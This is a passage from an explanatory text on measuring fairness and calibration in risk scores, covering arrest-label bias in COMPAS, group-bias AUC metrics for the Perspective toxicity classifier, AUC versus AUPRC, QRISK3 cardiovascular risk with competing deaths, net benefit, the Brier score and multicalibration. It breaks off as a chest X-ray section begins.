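Every rate in this dispute is based on new arrests, which are used as a proxy for new offences. Police in the United States solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. Some of the people the journalists counted as false positives may well have reoffended without being caught. If the chance of arrest after an offence differs by race, comparisons of error rates and of calibration can both be misleading.

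Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, but the police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in one group and 200 in the other. A score calibrated against arrests will average 0.30 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A reliability diagram would not reveal this error because it uses the same arrest records. Equalising the false positive rates would not fix it either, because the people counted as negatives include 100 unarrested reoffenders in the first group and 200 in the second.

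Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can make the risk of white defendants look too low by comparison. Bias in the inputs is easier to correct. If Black people who sell drugs are more likely to be arrested than white people who sell drugs, a model that includes race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants, but only if the outcome data it learns from are accurate.

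The size of the problem depends on the offence. Studies cited by Corbett-Davies and Goel find that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches what victims and offenders report, while drug arrests fall disproportionately on Black and Hispanic people. Corbett-Davies and Goel's figures of 21% and 12% for violent arrests are therefore more reliable than the base rates of 51% and 39%, which cover new arrests for many kinds of misdemeanours and felonies.

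## Toxic comment classifiers: AUC metrics built to detect group bias

Perspective is a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017, and publishers including the New York Times have used it to moderate reader comments. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. The labels come from human raters who judge the text itself, whereas COMPAS predicted a future arrest. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

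Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that named certain groups. Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman" and a very low score for "I am a man". Vasserman, in *Conversation—AI*, a talk about Jigsaw's work, reported a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today".

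In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments from this source were toxic, so by Bayes' rule roughly 0.03 × 0.096/0.005, or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that used only that word could give all of those comments a score of 0.58 and be calibrated. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the raters' labels were correct, but the data contained too few harmless comments about these groups for the model to learn that context mattered.

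Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, so that comments containing each identity term were toxic about as often as other comments of similar length. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after), while the differences in false positive rate between identity terms shrank by 29% in total.

### Why Jigsaw wanted a metric without a threshold

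Comparing false positive rates requires a threshold, but each website using Jigsaw's scores chose its own, and some used the scores only to sort comments. The harm also depends on how a site uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, it silences people whose comments score too high because they contain the word "gay". If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, those people's harmless comments appear sooner than everyone else's.

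AUC needs no threshold, but computing it separately for each group can miss a bias that raises all of one group's scores. Dixon and colleagues imagined three sets of comments, containing "tall", "average" or "short", and a model that gives all the "short" comments much higher scores. The AUC is 0.93 within each set because the model still usually ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. It falls to 0.79 when the sets are combined, but we can't tell from that figure which word is responsible.

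### Pinned AUC and why its makers withdrew it

Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed Pinned AUC. For a group g, it is the AUC on a sample made up of equal numbers of comments about the group and comments drawn from the full dataset. In the example, it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, which correctly identifies the affected group.

Like any pooled AUC, it is a weighted average of four comparisons. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the group's toxic and non-toxic comments, and D⁺ and D⁻ for those in the full dataset. If the base rates are π_g and π, the group supplies a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives in the combined sample:

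a = π_g / (π_g + π), b = (1 − π_g) / (2 − π_g − π).

The formula is then

Pinned AUC = ab·AUC(g⁺, g⁻) + a(1 − b)·AUC(g⁺, D⁻) + (1 − a)b·AUC(D⁺, g⁻) + (1 − a)(1 − b)·AUC(D⁺, D⁻).

The weights depend on the base rates, so the metric can change even if the model stays the same. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same team, acknowledges this weakness and warns that the metric can hide bias unless the evaluator carefully controls the class balance of the test data.

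Perspective's team later reported that, on test sentences of which half were toxic, the first version had an AUC of only 0.57 for toxic sentences about other groups against harmless ones containing "gay", the comparison that exposes inflated scores. The two comparisons involving toxic sentences with "gay" had AUCs of 0.98 and 1.0. Suppose that the AUC for the full dataset was 0.95. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences, each of the four comparisons has a weight of 25%, so the Pinned AUC is 0.875. Removing half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" would reduce the weight of the 0.57 to 17% and raise the Pinned AUC to 0.91 without any change to the model.

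An evaluator could therefore make a biased model look better by collecting fewer harmless comments about the group. Controlling the class balance would prevent this, but the metric would still combine different kinds of error in a single number. One of that number's four parts compares comments from the full dataset with one another, which has little to do with the group.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

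In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) instead reported the comparisons separately. They defined three AUCs for each group and called all comments outside the group the "background".

| Metric | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | Errors that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | Poor ranking within the group |
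| Background Positive, Subgroup Negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | Group | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| Background Negative, Subgroup Positive (BNSP) AUC | Group | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

The last two are cross-group AUCs, like the xAUC used on the COMPAS data.

Borkan and colleagues first tested two versions of Perspective on simple sentences made from templates, such as "I am" or "I hate all" followed by an identity term. The first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", so a harmless sentence with that word scored above a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. The later version, trained with added harmless text, raised this to 0.91 and the BPSN AUC for "gay" from 0.57 to 0.84. The other two AUCs were at least 0.98 for both words in both versions.

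AUCs of this kind miss score shifts that are too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. To detect these shifts, Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences about a group with other harmless sentences. In the later version, those containing "black" scored higher than the others about 82% of the time, even though the BPSN AUC rounded to 1.0. This matters to a site with a low threshold because the shift could push harmless comments above it.

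They then assembled 1.8 million real comments and had raters label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. The AUCs were lower and more varied than on the templates. Most errors were toxicity scores that were too high, so BPSN AUCs were lower than BNSP AUCs, especially for comments about Black people, gay people and Jews. This bias was smallest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people.

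The additional training text helped mainly with comments under 100 characters, which had shown the most bias and for which the team had added the most text. Results did not improve for short comments about Black or Asian people, for whom the team had added no harmless examples. Over comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. According to Vasserman, Jigsaw later ran a public contest in which more than 3,000 teams competed on a combination of the three AUCs and the overall AUC.

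### A low BPSN AUC does not prove that scores are inflated

The new metrics fix the fault in Pinned AUC. Each compares one set of toxic comments with one set of harmless comments, so removing half of either set at random leaves the AUC the same on average. The AUC can change if the distribution of scores in either set changes, for example because the tester removes the easiest harmless comments or changes the mix of groups in the background.

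But a real difference in risk between groups can lower the BPSN AUC of a calibrated score, as it lowered one of the cross-group AUCs in the clinic example. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28% of the comments about gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Suppose a classifier gives only three scores, and a group could differ from the background in one of two ways. In the first, the group has a higher base rate and its scores are calibrated. In the second, the group has the same risks as the background, but the classifier gives a score of 0.3 to half of the comments that should score 0.02. The table shows how many comments per 1,000 get each score, with the toxic share in brackets.

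| | Background | Riskier group, calibrated | Equal risk, scores shifted up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.02 | 850 (2%) | 350 (2%) | 425 (2%) |
| Score 0.3 | 120 (30%) | 520 (30%) | 545 (8%) |
| Score 0.9 | 30 (90%) | 130 (90%) | 30 (90%) |
| Base rate | 8% | 28% | 8% |
| AUC within the group | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| BPSN AUC | | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| BNSP AUC | | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Both groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.71 and a much higher BNSP AUC, the pattern that Borkan and colleagues interpret as a skew towards toxicity. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by checking calibration within each group. At a score of 0.3, 30% of the riskier group's comments are toxic, the same as in the background. In the group with shifted scores, only 8% of comments with that score are toxic, so a score of 0.3 is far too high.

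A toxicity classifier can pass this check and still rely too heavily on identity terms. Nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will be arrested, but a careful reader can usually see that a comment about a film festival is harmless. A classifier may be calibrated even if it ignores the rest of that comment and scores it 0.3 because many other comments with the same identity term are toxic. Template sentences can expose this reliance, because changing "tall" to "gay" in a harmless sentence does not make it toxic.

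### Perspective's scores were not probabilities of toxicity

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a question on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested the scores on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets evenly across the range of scores, and five trained annotators labelled each one. Perspective ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, but a score of 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20% chance that a majority of the annotators would call the tweet toxic. The scores were also much too high compared with any single annotator's labels. Recalibration lowered the Brier score on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06 without improving the ranking.

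Part of the explanation may be how Jigsaw scaled the scores. It normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. If only 8% of comments are toxic and each label's score distribution stays the same, the odds become (7/3) × (0.08/0.92), or a probability of 17%.

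The same calculation shows a conflict between the AUC metrics and calibration. If toxic comments have the same score distribution whether or not they mention a group, and the same is true of harmless comments, then a classifier's Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs all equal its AUC within the background, so by these metrics it has no bias. But if 28% of comments about the group are toxic, compared with 8% of background comments, a score of 0.7 means a 48% chance of toxicity for a comment about the group and 17% for a background comment. Kleinberg and colleagues proved the same conflict for risk scores.

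Any recalibration also depends on the version of the model, and Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic in a widely used benchmark. They also review evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. They note that outsiders could measure these gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data. They have archived scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so researchers can keep studying Perspective after it closes.

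### The area under the precision-recall curve

Toxic comments are rare, and many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead of AUC when positives are rare. The curve plots precision against the TPR, also called recall, at every threshold. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 but an AUPRC close to the base rate.

The usual argument for AUPRC is that a low false positive rate can still mean many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and a classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% at some threshold. The classifier flags 90 toxic comments and 495 harmless ones, so its precision is about 15%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends the precision-recall curve for this reason.

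McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight errors. Let T be the score of a randomly chosen positive. For continuous scores,

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(T)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(T) / P(S > T)].

The second formula follows from Bayes' rule, because 1 − precision equals (1 − π) · FPR(t) / P(S > t), where P(S > t) is the share of all cases flagged at threshold t. A given false positive rate therefore makes 1 − precision 25 times as large at a threshold that flags 2% of cases as at one that flags 50%.

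Suppose a classifier ranks ten comments from the highest score to the lowest, and the toxic ones are in positions 2, 3 and 10. Swapping the comments in positions 1 and 2 would correct one mistake, and swapping those in positions 9 and 10 would correct another. Either swap alone raises the AUC from 0.57 to 0.62. The first raises the AUPRC, calculated as the mean of the precision at each toxic comment, from 0.49 to 0.66, but the second raises it only to 0.50.

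This weighting can favour the group with the higher base rate, because more of its cases have high scores. McDermott and colleagues prove this for an extreme case, in which scores are calibrated in the group with the lower base rate and that base rate approaches zero. The correction that would improve AUPRC most then lies entirely within the other group with probability approaching 1. They caution that perfect calibration is a restrictive assumption.

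A simulation used two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. Choosing random changes to the ranking by their effect on AUC improved the ranking within both groups. Choosing them by their effect on AUPRC improved the ranking within the group with the higher base rate but worsened it within the other. The evidence from real data is weaker. It comes from models trained on four public datasets, with groups compared by sex and by race. Results were mixed where base rates were similar, but AUPRC favoured the higher-base-rate group more strongly as the difference in base rates grew (a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons).

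AUPRC can also be misleading when used to compare groups directly. The clinic's groups A and B have the same within-group AUC (0.754) and the same Brier score, but their AUPRCs are 0.76 and 0.64. Scores are calibrated and equally spread out in both groups, and the gap arises because A has more sick people. An auditor would be wrong to treat the gap as evidence that the model works worse for B.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for general model comparisons, for uses where misses are harmful, and where several groups must benefit. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. False alarms still matter to a moderator with a limited budget, but that is a reason to check precision at the threshold in use. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026)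 rejects AUC because AUC does not limit the share of flagged cases that are false positives. It also rejects AUPRC, and instead maximizes TPR within such a limit.

Later work mostly supports the criticism of using AUPRC to compare groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that AUPRC is usually lower than AUC when positives are rare because the two measure different things, not because AUC exaggerates performance. *SubROC* (2025), which presents a method for finding groups on which a model does badly, found that AUPRC depends on each group's class ratio and that AUC identified underperforming groups more consistently. But *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, measures fairness by the largest difference in AUPRC between groups.

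One proposed remedy is to rescale precision and recall relative to the base rate before calculating the area. The software package *meval* (2025) offers this for comparing groups, but its documentation warns that the area is often undefined for small samples with few positives, which are common when an evaluator divides a dataset into many groups.

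## Cardiovascular risk scores: age, AUC and the treatment threshold

The AUC of a medical risk score depends heavily on how much the patients differ in age. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whom to offer a statin, ranks patients by risk very well across all adults but much less well among people of similar age. It also overestimates the risk of many older patients, which the AUC does not show. How much either weakness affects treatment depends on the risk threshold for offering a statin.

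### What QRISK3 predicts

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Cardiovascular disease here means coronary heart disease, a stroke caused by a blocked artery, or a mini-stroke. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, fitted separate equations for women and men to the records of 7.89 million patients in England and tested them on another 2.67 million. The inputs include age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, neighbourhood deprivation and several illnesses.

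The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues clinical guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 who do not already have the disease. It excludes some patients whose risk is high anyway, such as those with type 1 diabetes, and advises doctors to consider everyone aged 85 or older to be at increased risk. The treatment threshold, which was 20% until 2014, is now 10%. NICE's *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, a quality standard updated in 2025, says that adults with a risk of 10% or more should receive a statin or another lipid-lowering drug. Under the cost formula, this threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless prescription.

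The American counterpart is PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association published in 2023 for people aged 30 to 79. Its main outcome includes heart failure, so a 10% risk means something different in each system. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline uses a PREVENT risk of 7.5% as the threshold for treating mildly raised blood pressure with drugs.

### Why the C-statistic is lower in every age band

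Studies of these scores usually report Harrell's C-statistic, a measure similar to AUC for patients followed for different lengths of time. Among pairs of patients for which the records show who had an event first, it is the share in which that person had the higher score. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) reports it for QRISK3 in about 495,000 women and 473,000 men from British general practices.

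| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |

The AUC for all ages combined is well above the AUC in any single age band. Women aged 80 to 84 in these records had about 44 first events per 1,000 person-years, compared with 0.3 among women aged 25 to 29. So when one person in a pair has an event and the other does not, the first is usually much older, and age alone is enough to rank them correctly.

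An invented population of 1,000 patients shows how large this effect can be. Half are in their late forties and half in their late seventies, and the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Score | Younger: people | Younger: events | Older: people | Older: events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 160 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| 15% | 40 | 6 | 160 | 24 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 90 |
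| All | 500 | 20 | 500 | 116 |

The AUC is 0.69 among the younger patients and 0.62 among the older ones, but 0.77 for all patients together. In 47% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the person with the event is in the older group and the person without one is in the younger group. The score ranks 99% of those pairs correctly. A score based only on age group would have a pooled AUC of 0.70.

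A researcher can thus raise a C-statistic by including more 25-year-olds, without improving the model. A narrower age range can lower it. UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69, and among them the C-statistic of QRISK3 was only 0.72 for women and 0.70 for men, though the volunteers' better-than-average health may also contribute. C-statistics from different studies are therefore of little use for judging whether QRISK3 or PREVENT is better, unless the patients are similar.

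Both groups' scores are calibrated by construction, so the lower AUC in the older group does not mean that its scores are wrong. The scores of two random older patients differ by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 for two younger patients. But the AUC of a calibrated score depends on this spread relative to π(1 − π), which is almost five times as large in the older group. The older group's spread is therefore small for a group in which 23% of people have an event. As in the clinic's group C, only better information about the patients could raise the AUC.

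### Deaths from other causes

QRISK3 has a calibration problem in older people. Its equations come from Cox regression, a standard method for survival data, which treats a patient who dies of cancer the same way as one who moves to another practice. It assumes that both would have had the same later risk of heart disease as the patients who remain in the data. But someone who has died can no longer have a heart attack, so the predictions are too high where deaths from other causes ("competing risks") are common. In the British records, about 20% of people aged 75 to 84 died of something else during follow-up, compared with about 0.5% of those aged 25 to 44.

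In a hypothetical group of 100 people aged 80, 20 develop cardiovascular disease within five years and 20 die of other causes, which leaves 60. In the next five years, 12 of the 60 develop the disease, so the ten-year risk is 32%. The standard method combines the 20% risk in each five-year period as 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, which would be the ten-year risk if nobody died of other causes first. A doctor considering a statin needs the 32% figure, because the drug cannot prevent cardiovascular disease in a patient who would die of something else before developing it.

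When Livingstone and colleagues allowed for competing deaths in the observed risk, QRISK3 overestimated risk in middle-aged and older patients, and the overestimate was larger at higher scores. QRISK3 also overestimated risk in older people when they calculated observed risk by the conventional method, so competing deaths are not the only cause. Its developers used records going back to 1998, and cardiovascular disease has since become less common, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

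To correct the problem, Livingstone and colleagues built CRISK, which uses the same inputs as QRISK3 but models the chance of having an event before dying of something else. A second version, CRISK-CCI, adds a count of other serious illnesses. PREVENT also adjusts for deaths from other causes.

| Model | C-statistic, women | C-statistic, men | Overall calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 0.863 | 0.832 | Too high, especially at high scores |
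| CRISK | 0.863 | 0.833 | Better; slightly high for women, low for men |
| CRISK-CCI | 0.864 | 0.819 | Best |

In women, the C-statistic barely reflects the improvement in calibration. In men, CRISK-CCI has the lowest C-statistic but the best overall calibration. The comparison somewhat favours the new models, because Livingstone and colleagues built and tested them on patients from the same database, while QRISK3 was developed on a different one. Even CRISK-CCI overestimated risk in older men with high scores.

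The choice of model also affects who gets treatment. Among men with a QRISK3 risk between 10% and 12.5%, 44% had a CRISK-CCI risk below the 10% threshold. Women flagged only by CRISK-CCI were younger on average than those flagged only by QRISK3 (58 versus 63), and more of them smoked (40% versus 20%).

### One threshold for young and old

At the 10% threshold, the calibrated score in the invented population gives very different error rates in the two age groups.

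| At t = 10% | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 of 500 | 460 of 500 |
| TPR | 6/20 = 30% | 114/116 = 98% |
| FPR | 34/480 = 7% | 346/384 = 90% |
| Precision | 6/40 = 15% | 114/460 = 25% |

Most younger people who go on to have a heart attack or stroke get no statin, while nearly all older people get one whether they need it or not. Livingstone and colleagues report flagged patients and events by sex but not by age. At the 10% threshold, QRISK3 flagged 16% of women, including 68% of those who went on to have an event, with a false positive rate of about 15%. It flagged 24% of men, including 71% of those who had an event, with a false positive rate of about 22%. These figures are averages over all ages and probably hide a contrast between younger and older people like the one in the table.

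The contrast is another case of infra-marginality, since far more of the older patients have risks above the common threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5% for the younger group would catch 8 more of its 20 events, but would also mean treating another 160 people.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harms and benefits at each age. A stroke at 48 may take away decades of healthy life, but a younger patient would also have to take pills for many more years. NICE uses the same 10-year risk threshold at all ages, and suggests that doctors consider a lifetime risk tool when talking to people who score below 10%, or to people under 40 with risk factors. A 35-year-old smoker, for example, can have a high lifetime risk despite a low 10-year risk.

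### Net benefit

Neither a pair of error rates nor an AUC says whether using a score does more good than harm. *Net benefit*, which medical statisticians developed for this purpose, puts true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. By the cost formula, the weight t/(1 − t) is how bad a false positive must be, relative to a miss, for t to be the right threshold. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, and nine needless prescriptions cancel out one useful one.

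For the 1,000 invented patients at t = 10%:

- The score flags 500 people, 120 of whom would have an event. Net benefit is 0.120 − 0.380/9 = 0.078.
- Treating everyone gives 0.136 − 0.864/9 = 0.040.
- Treating the older group and nobody else gives 0.116 − 0.384/9 = 0.073.
- Treating nobody gives 0.

Using the score is equivalent to finding 78 future patients per 1,000 people with no needless prescriptions. Most of that benefit comes from age. The other risk factors add the equivalent of between four and five patients per 1,000 over a simple age rule.

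Miscalibration reduces net benefit only if it moves someone across the treatment threshold. QRISK3 overestimates risk most at high scores, where a patient would qualify for a statin anyway, so it loses less net benefit at a 10% threshold than you might expect from its reliability diagram for older people. The loss comes from patients whose true risk is a little below 10% but whose predicted risk is above it.

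In the British data, at the 10% threshold, CRISK-CCI flagged 73,029 women, 8,542 of whom had a recorded event, while QRISK3 flagged 79,825, of whom 8,849 did. This gives a rough net benefit of 2.8 per 1,000 women for CRISK-CCI and 1.9 for QRISK3. Both figures are too low, and the advantage of CRISK-CCI is uncertain, because half of the patients had no more than about five years of follow-up and the counts miss many later events. CRISK-CCI flagged 6,796 fewer women than QRISK3, and this difference accounts for 307 recorded events, or 4.5%. If full follow-up doubled that to 9%, close to the threshold, most of the advantage would disappear.

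### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

Net benefit requires a threshold, and people may disagree about the right one. Some patients dislike taking a daily pill much more than others do. One solution is to average the loss from decisions over many thresholds, as the Brier score does.

Suppose a false positive has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t, so that t is the right threshold. Suppose also that every value of t between 0 and 1 has equal weight.

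- A patient with score s who has an event goes untreated at every threshold above s. The average cost is ∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2.
- A patient with score s who has no event gets needless treatment at every threshold up to s. The average cost is ∫₀ˢ t dt = s²/2.

Each is half the squared difference between score and outcome, so the average cost over all patients is half the Brier score. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, trace this result back to the 1960s. (They state it without the factor of one half, which makes no difference when comparing models.)

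The equal weights are a drawback in medicine because half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a needless statin would count as worse than a missed heart attack. Suppose one model gives the 1,000 patients the right scores, except that it reports 45% for the 300 whose risk is 30%. A second model gives each patient the average risk of their age group, either 4% or 23.2%.

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit at 10% |
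|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 0.77 | 0.104 | 0.078 |
| 30% reported as 45% | 0.77 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| Age group only | 0.70 | 0.108 | 0.073 |

The age-only model has a better Brier score than the model that exaggerates high risks, although that second model leads to better decisions at the 10% treatment threshold. Its errors lie between 30% and 45%, a range in which no doctor who prescribes statins sets a threshold.

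Some medical statisticians have rejected the Brier score on these grounds. Flores and colleagues reply that the average should cover only plausible thresholds. For a range of 5% to 20%, they raise scores below 5% to 5% and lower scores above 20% to 20%, calculate the squared errors, and subtract the error that even perfect predictions would have. The average decision loss over that range is then 0.060 for the exaggerating model and 0.066 for the age-only model, so the exaggerating model sensibly ranks ahead again. Someone still has to choose the range, but doctors and patients can often agree on limits when they cannot agree on a single threshold.

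### Which metric for which decision

Flores and colleagues sort the common metrics by whether the decision-maker judges each case separately or has to pick a fixed number of cases, K, and by whether the threshold, or K, is known in advance or may vary.

| | Known in advance | Varies |
|---|---|---|
| Each case separately | Net benefit; accuracy, if both errors are equally bad | Brier score, log loss |
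| The top K cases | Precision and TPR among the top K | AUC, AUPRC |

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It is also an average of decision losses over thresholds, with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, so it suits problems in which one kind of error is far worse than the other.

Prescribing statins belongs in the top row of the table, because treating one patient does not stop a doctor from treating another. A practice that has time to assess only 300 patients this year has a top-K problem and would do well to call in those with the highest estimated risk. Published evaluations often use a metric from the wrong cell of the table. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences, and AUC was the most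 common at the third, which specialises in health. Few papers used the Brier score or log loss.

There is still a reasonable case for AUC. Developers often do not know what threshold users will choose, and they can compute AUC without guessing it. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, so it makes sense to look for a model that ranks well and then recalibrate it. AUC measures what the model could achieve after recalibration.

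The reply concerns what AUC implies about costs. Flores and colleagues give a result by the statistician David Hand, which holds for calibrated scores:

AUC = 1 − (average decision cost) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the thresholds in the average come from *the model's own scores*. For the 1,000 patients, the correct model puts 30% of the weight on a threshold of 2%, where a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless prescription, and another 30% on a threshold of 30%, where it is only 2.3 times as bad. The age-only model puts half the weight on 4% and half on 23.2%. Read as a measure of decision costs, AUC judges the two models by different standards, and neither standard came from a doctor or a patient.

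This objection does not apply to AUC as a measure of ranking, and a developer may still use AUC to find out whether a new blood test adds information. But a higher AUC does not show that patients will get better treatment. To show that, an evaluator needs to calculate net benefit at the thresholds doctors use and check calibration there. The evaluator should also calculate any AUC on patients like those who will receive the score.

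### Multicalibration

QRISK3 is well calibrated in some groups and not in others, and patients belong to many groups at once. Checking each characteristic separately can miss errors in combinations. Suppose 4,000 people all have a score of 10%, with 1,000 in each of four categories:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% have an event | 6% |
| Men | 6% | 14% |

The score is calibrated for women, men, smokers and non-smokers, since each group has an average risk of 10%, but it gives the wrong risk for everyone in the table.

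*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. The usual algorithm adjusts an existing model:

1. List the groups, and choose a tolerance, such as two percentage points, and a minimum number of cases.
2. Take data with known outcomes and sort the cases in each group by score.
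3. Find a group and score level with enough cases in which the average score differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance.
4. Shift the scores of those cases by the difference.
5. Return to step 3, because the shift may have changed the calibration of overlapping groups. Stop when no gap exceeds the tolerance.
6. Check the result on new data.

In the example, adding women who smoke to the list of women, men, smokers and non-smokers is enough to correct the scores for all four combinations of sex and smoking status. The first gap appears among women who smoke, whose scores rise to 14%. The women still at 10% are now all non-smokers, with an observed frequency of 6%, so their scores fall to 6%. The smokers still at 10% are all men, and their scores also fall to 6%. That leaves male non-smokers, whose scores rise to 14%.

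Each correction shifts the predictions for a share w of all cases by a gap of δ, which lowers the Brier score on the data by wδ². Because the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, the procedure must stop after at most 1/(wδ²) corrections, where w and δ are the smallest values that trigger a correction.

Unlike a single recalibration curve, multicalibration can improve the ranking, because it uses information about group membership. Among the 4,000 people, the AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.61. The gain will be much smaller if the original model already uses the same characteristics well, as QRISK3 is designed to do with age and smoking.

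Barda and colleagues tested the method on two clinical scores in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021). One was the American cardiovascular equations that preceded PREVENT, and the other was a score that predicts bone fractures. In the records of more than a million patients of an Israeli health organisation, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The method reduced the variance in calibration between subgroups by more than 90% for both scores.

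Multicalibration post-processing is not always worth the effort. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen and colleagues compared many models on tabular data, images and text. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in subgroups too, and ordinary recalibration sometimes achieved much of the same improvement as multicalibration. The clinical scores in Israel were an exception, perhaps because their developers had fitted them to people in other countries.

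Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a doctor with a fixed treatment threshold only needs each score to be on the correct side of it. If the threshold or the base rate may vary, the scores need to be accurate only across the corresponding range. A hospital with a 10% threshold could therefore look first for subgroups in which a score near 10% corresponds to a clearly higher or lower risk, and ignore a subgroup in which a score of 40% should be 33%.

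The main constraint is the amount of data needed. Estimating a risk of about 10% to within two percentage points takes roughly 900 patients with complete follow-up, in every subgroup and at every score level that the algorithm adjusts. With fewer patients, the algorithm may replace a real but modest error with a random one. British general practice records contain enough older people and enough people with several illnesses, the groups in which QRISK3 does worst. The observed frequencies must also allow for deaths from other causes. If they come from the conventional method, which ignores those deaths, the algorithm will adjust the 80-year-olds' scores towards 36% instead of the correct 32%.

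## Chest X-ray classifiers: what a gap between patient groups can mean

When a classifier's error rates differ between groups at one threshold, the cause may be the patients, the scores, the labels or how patients entered the dataset. Researchers have argued about these causes in chest X-ray classifiers since 2021, when a study in *Nature Medicine* reported that such models wrongly classify patients from some disadvantaged groups as healthy more often than other patients.

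### The 2021 study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on each of three public collections of X-rays and on all three combined.

| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 223,648 | 64,740 |
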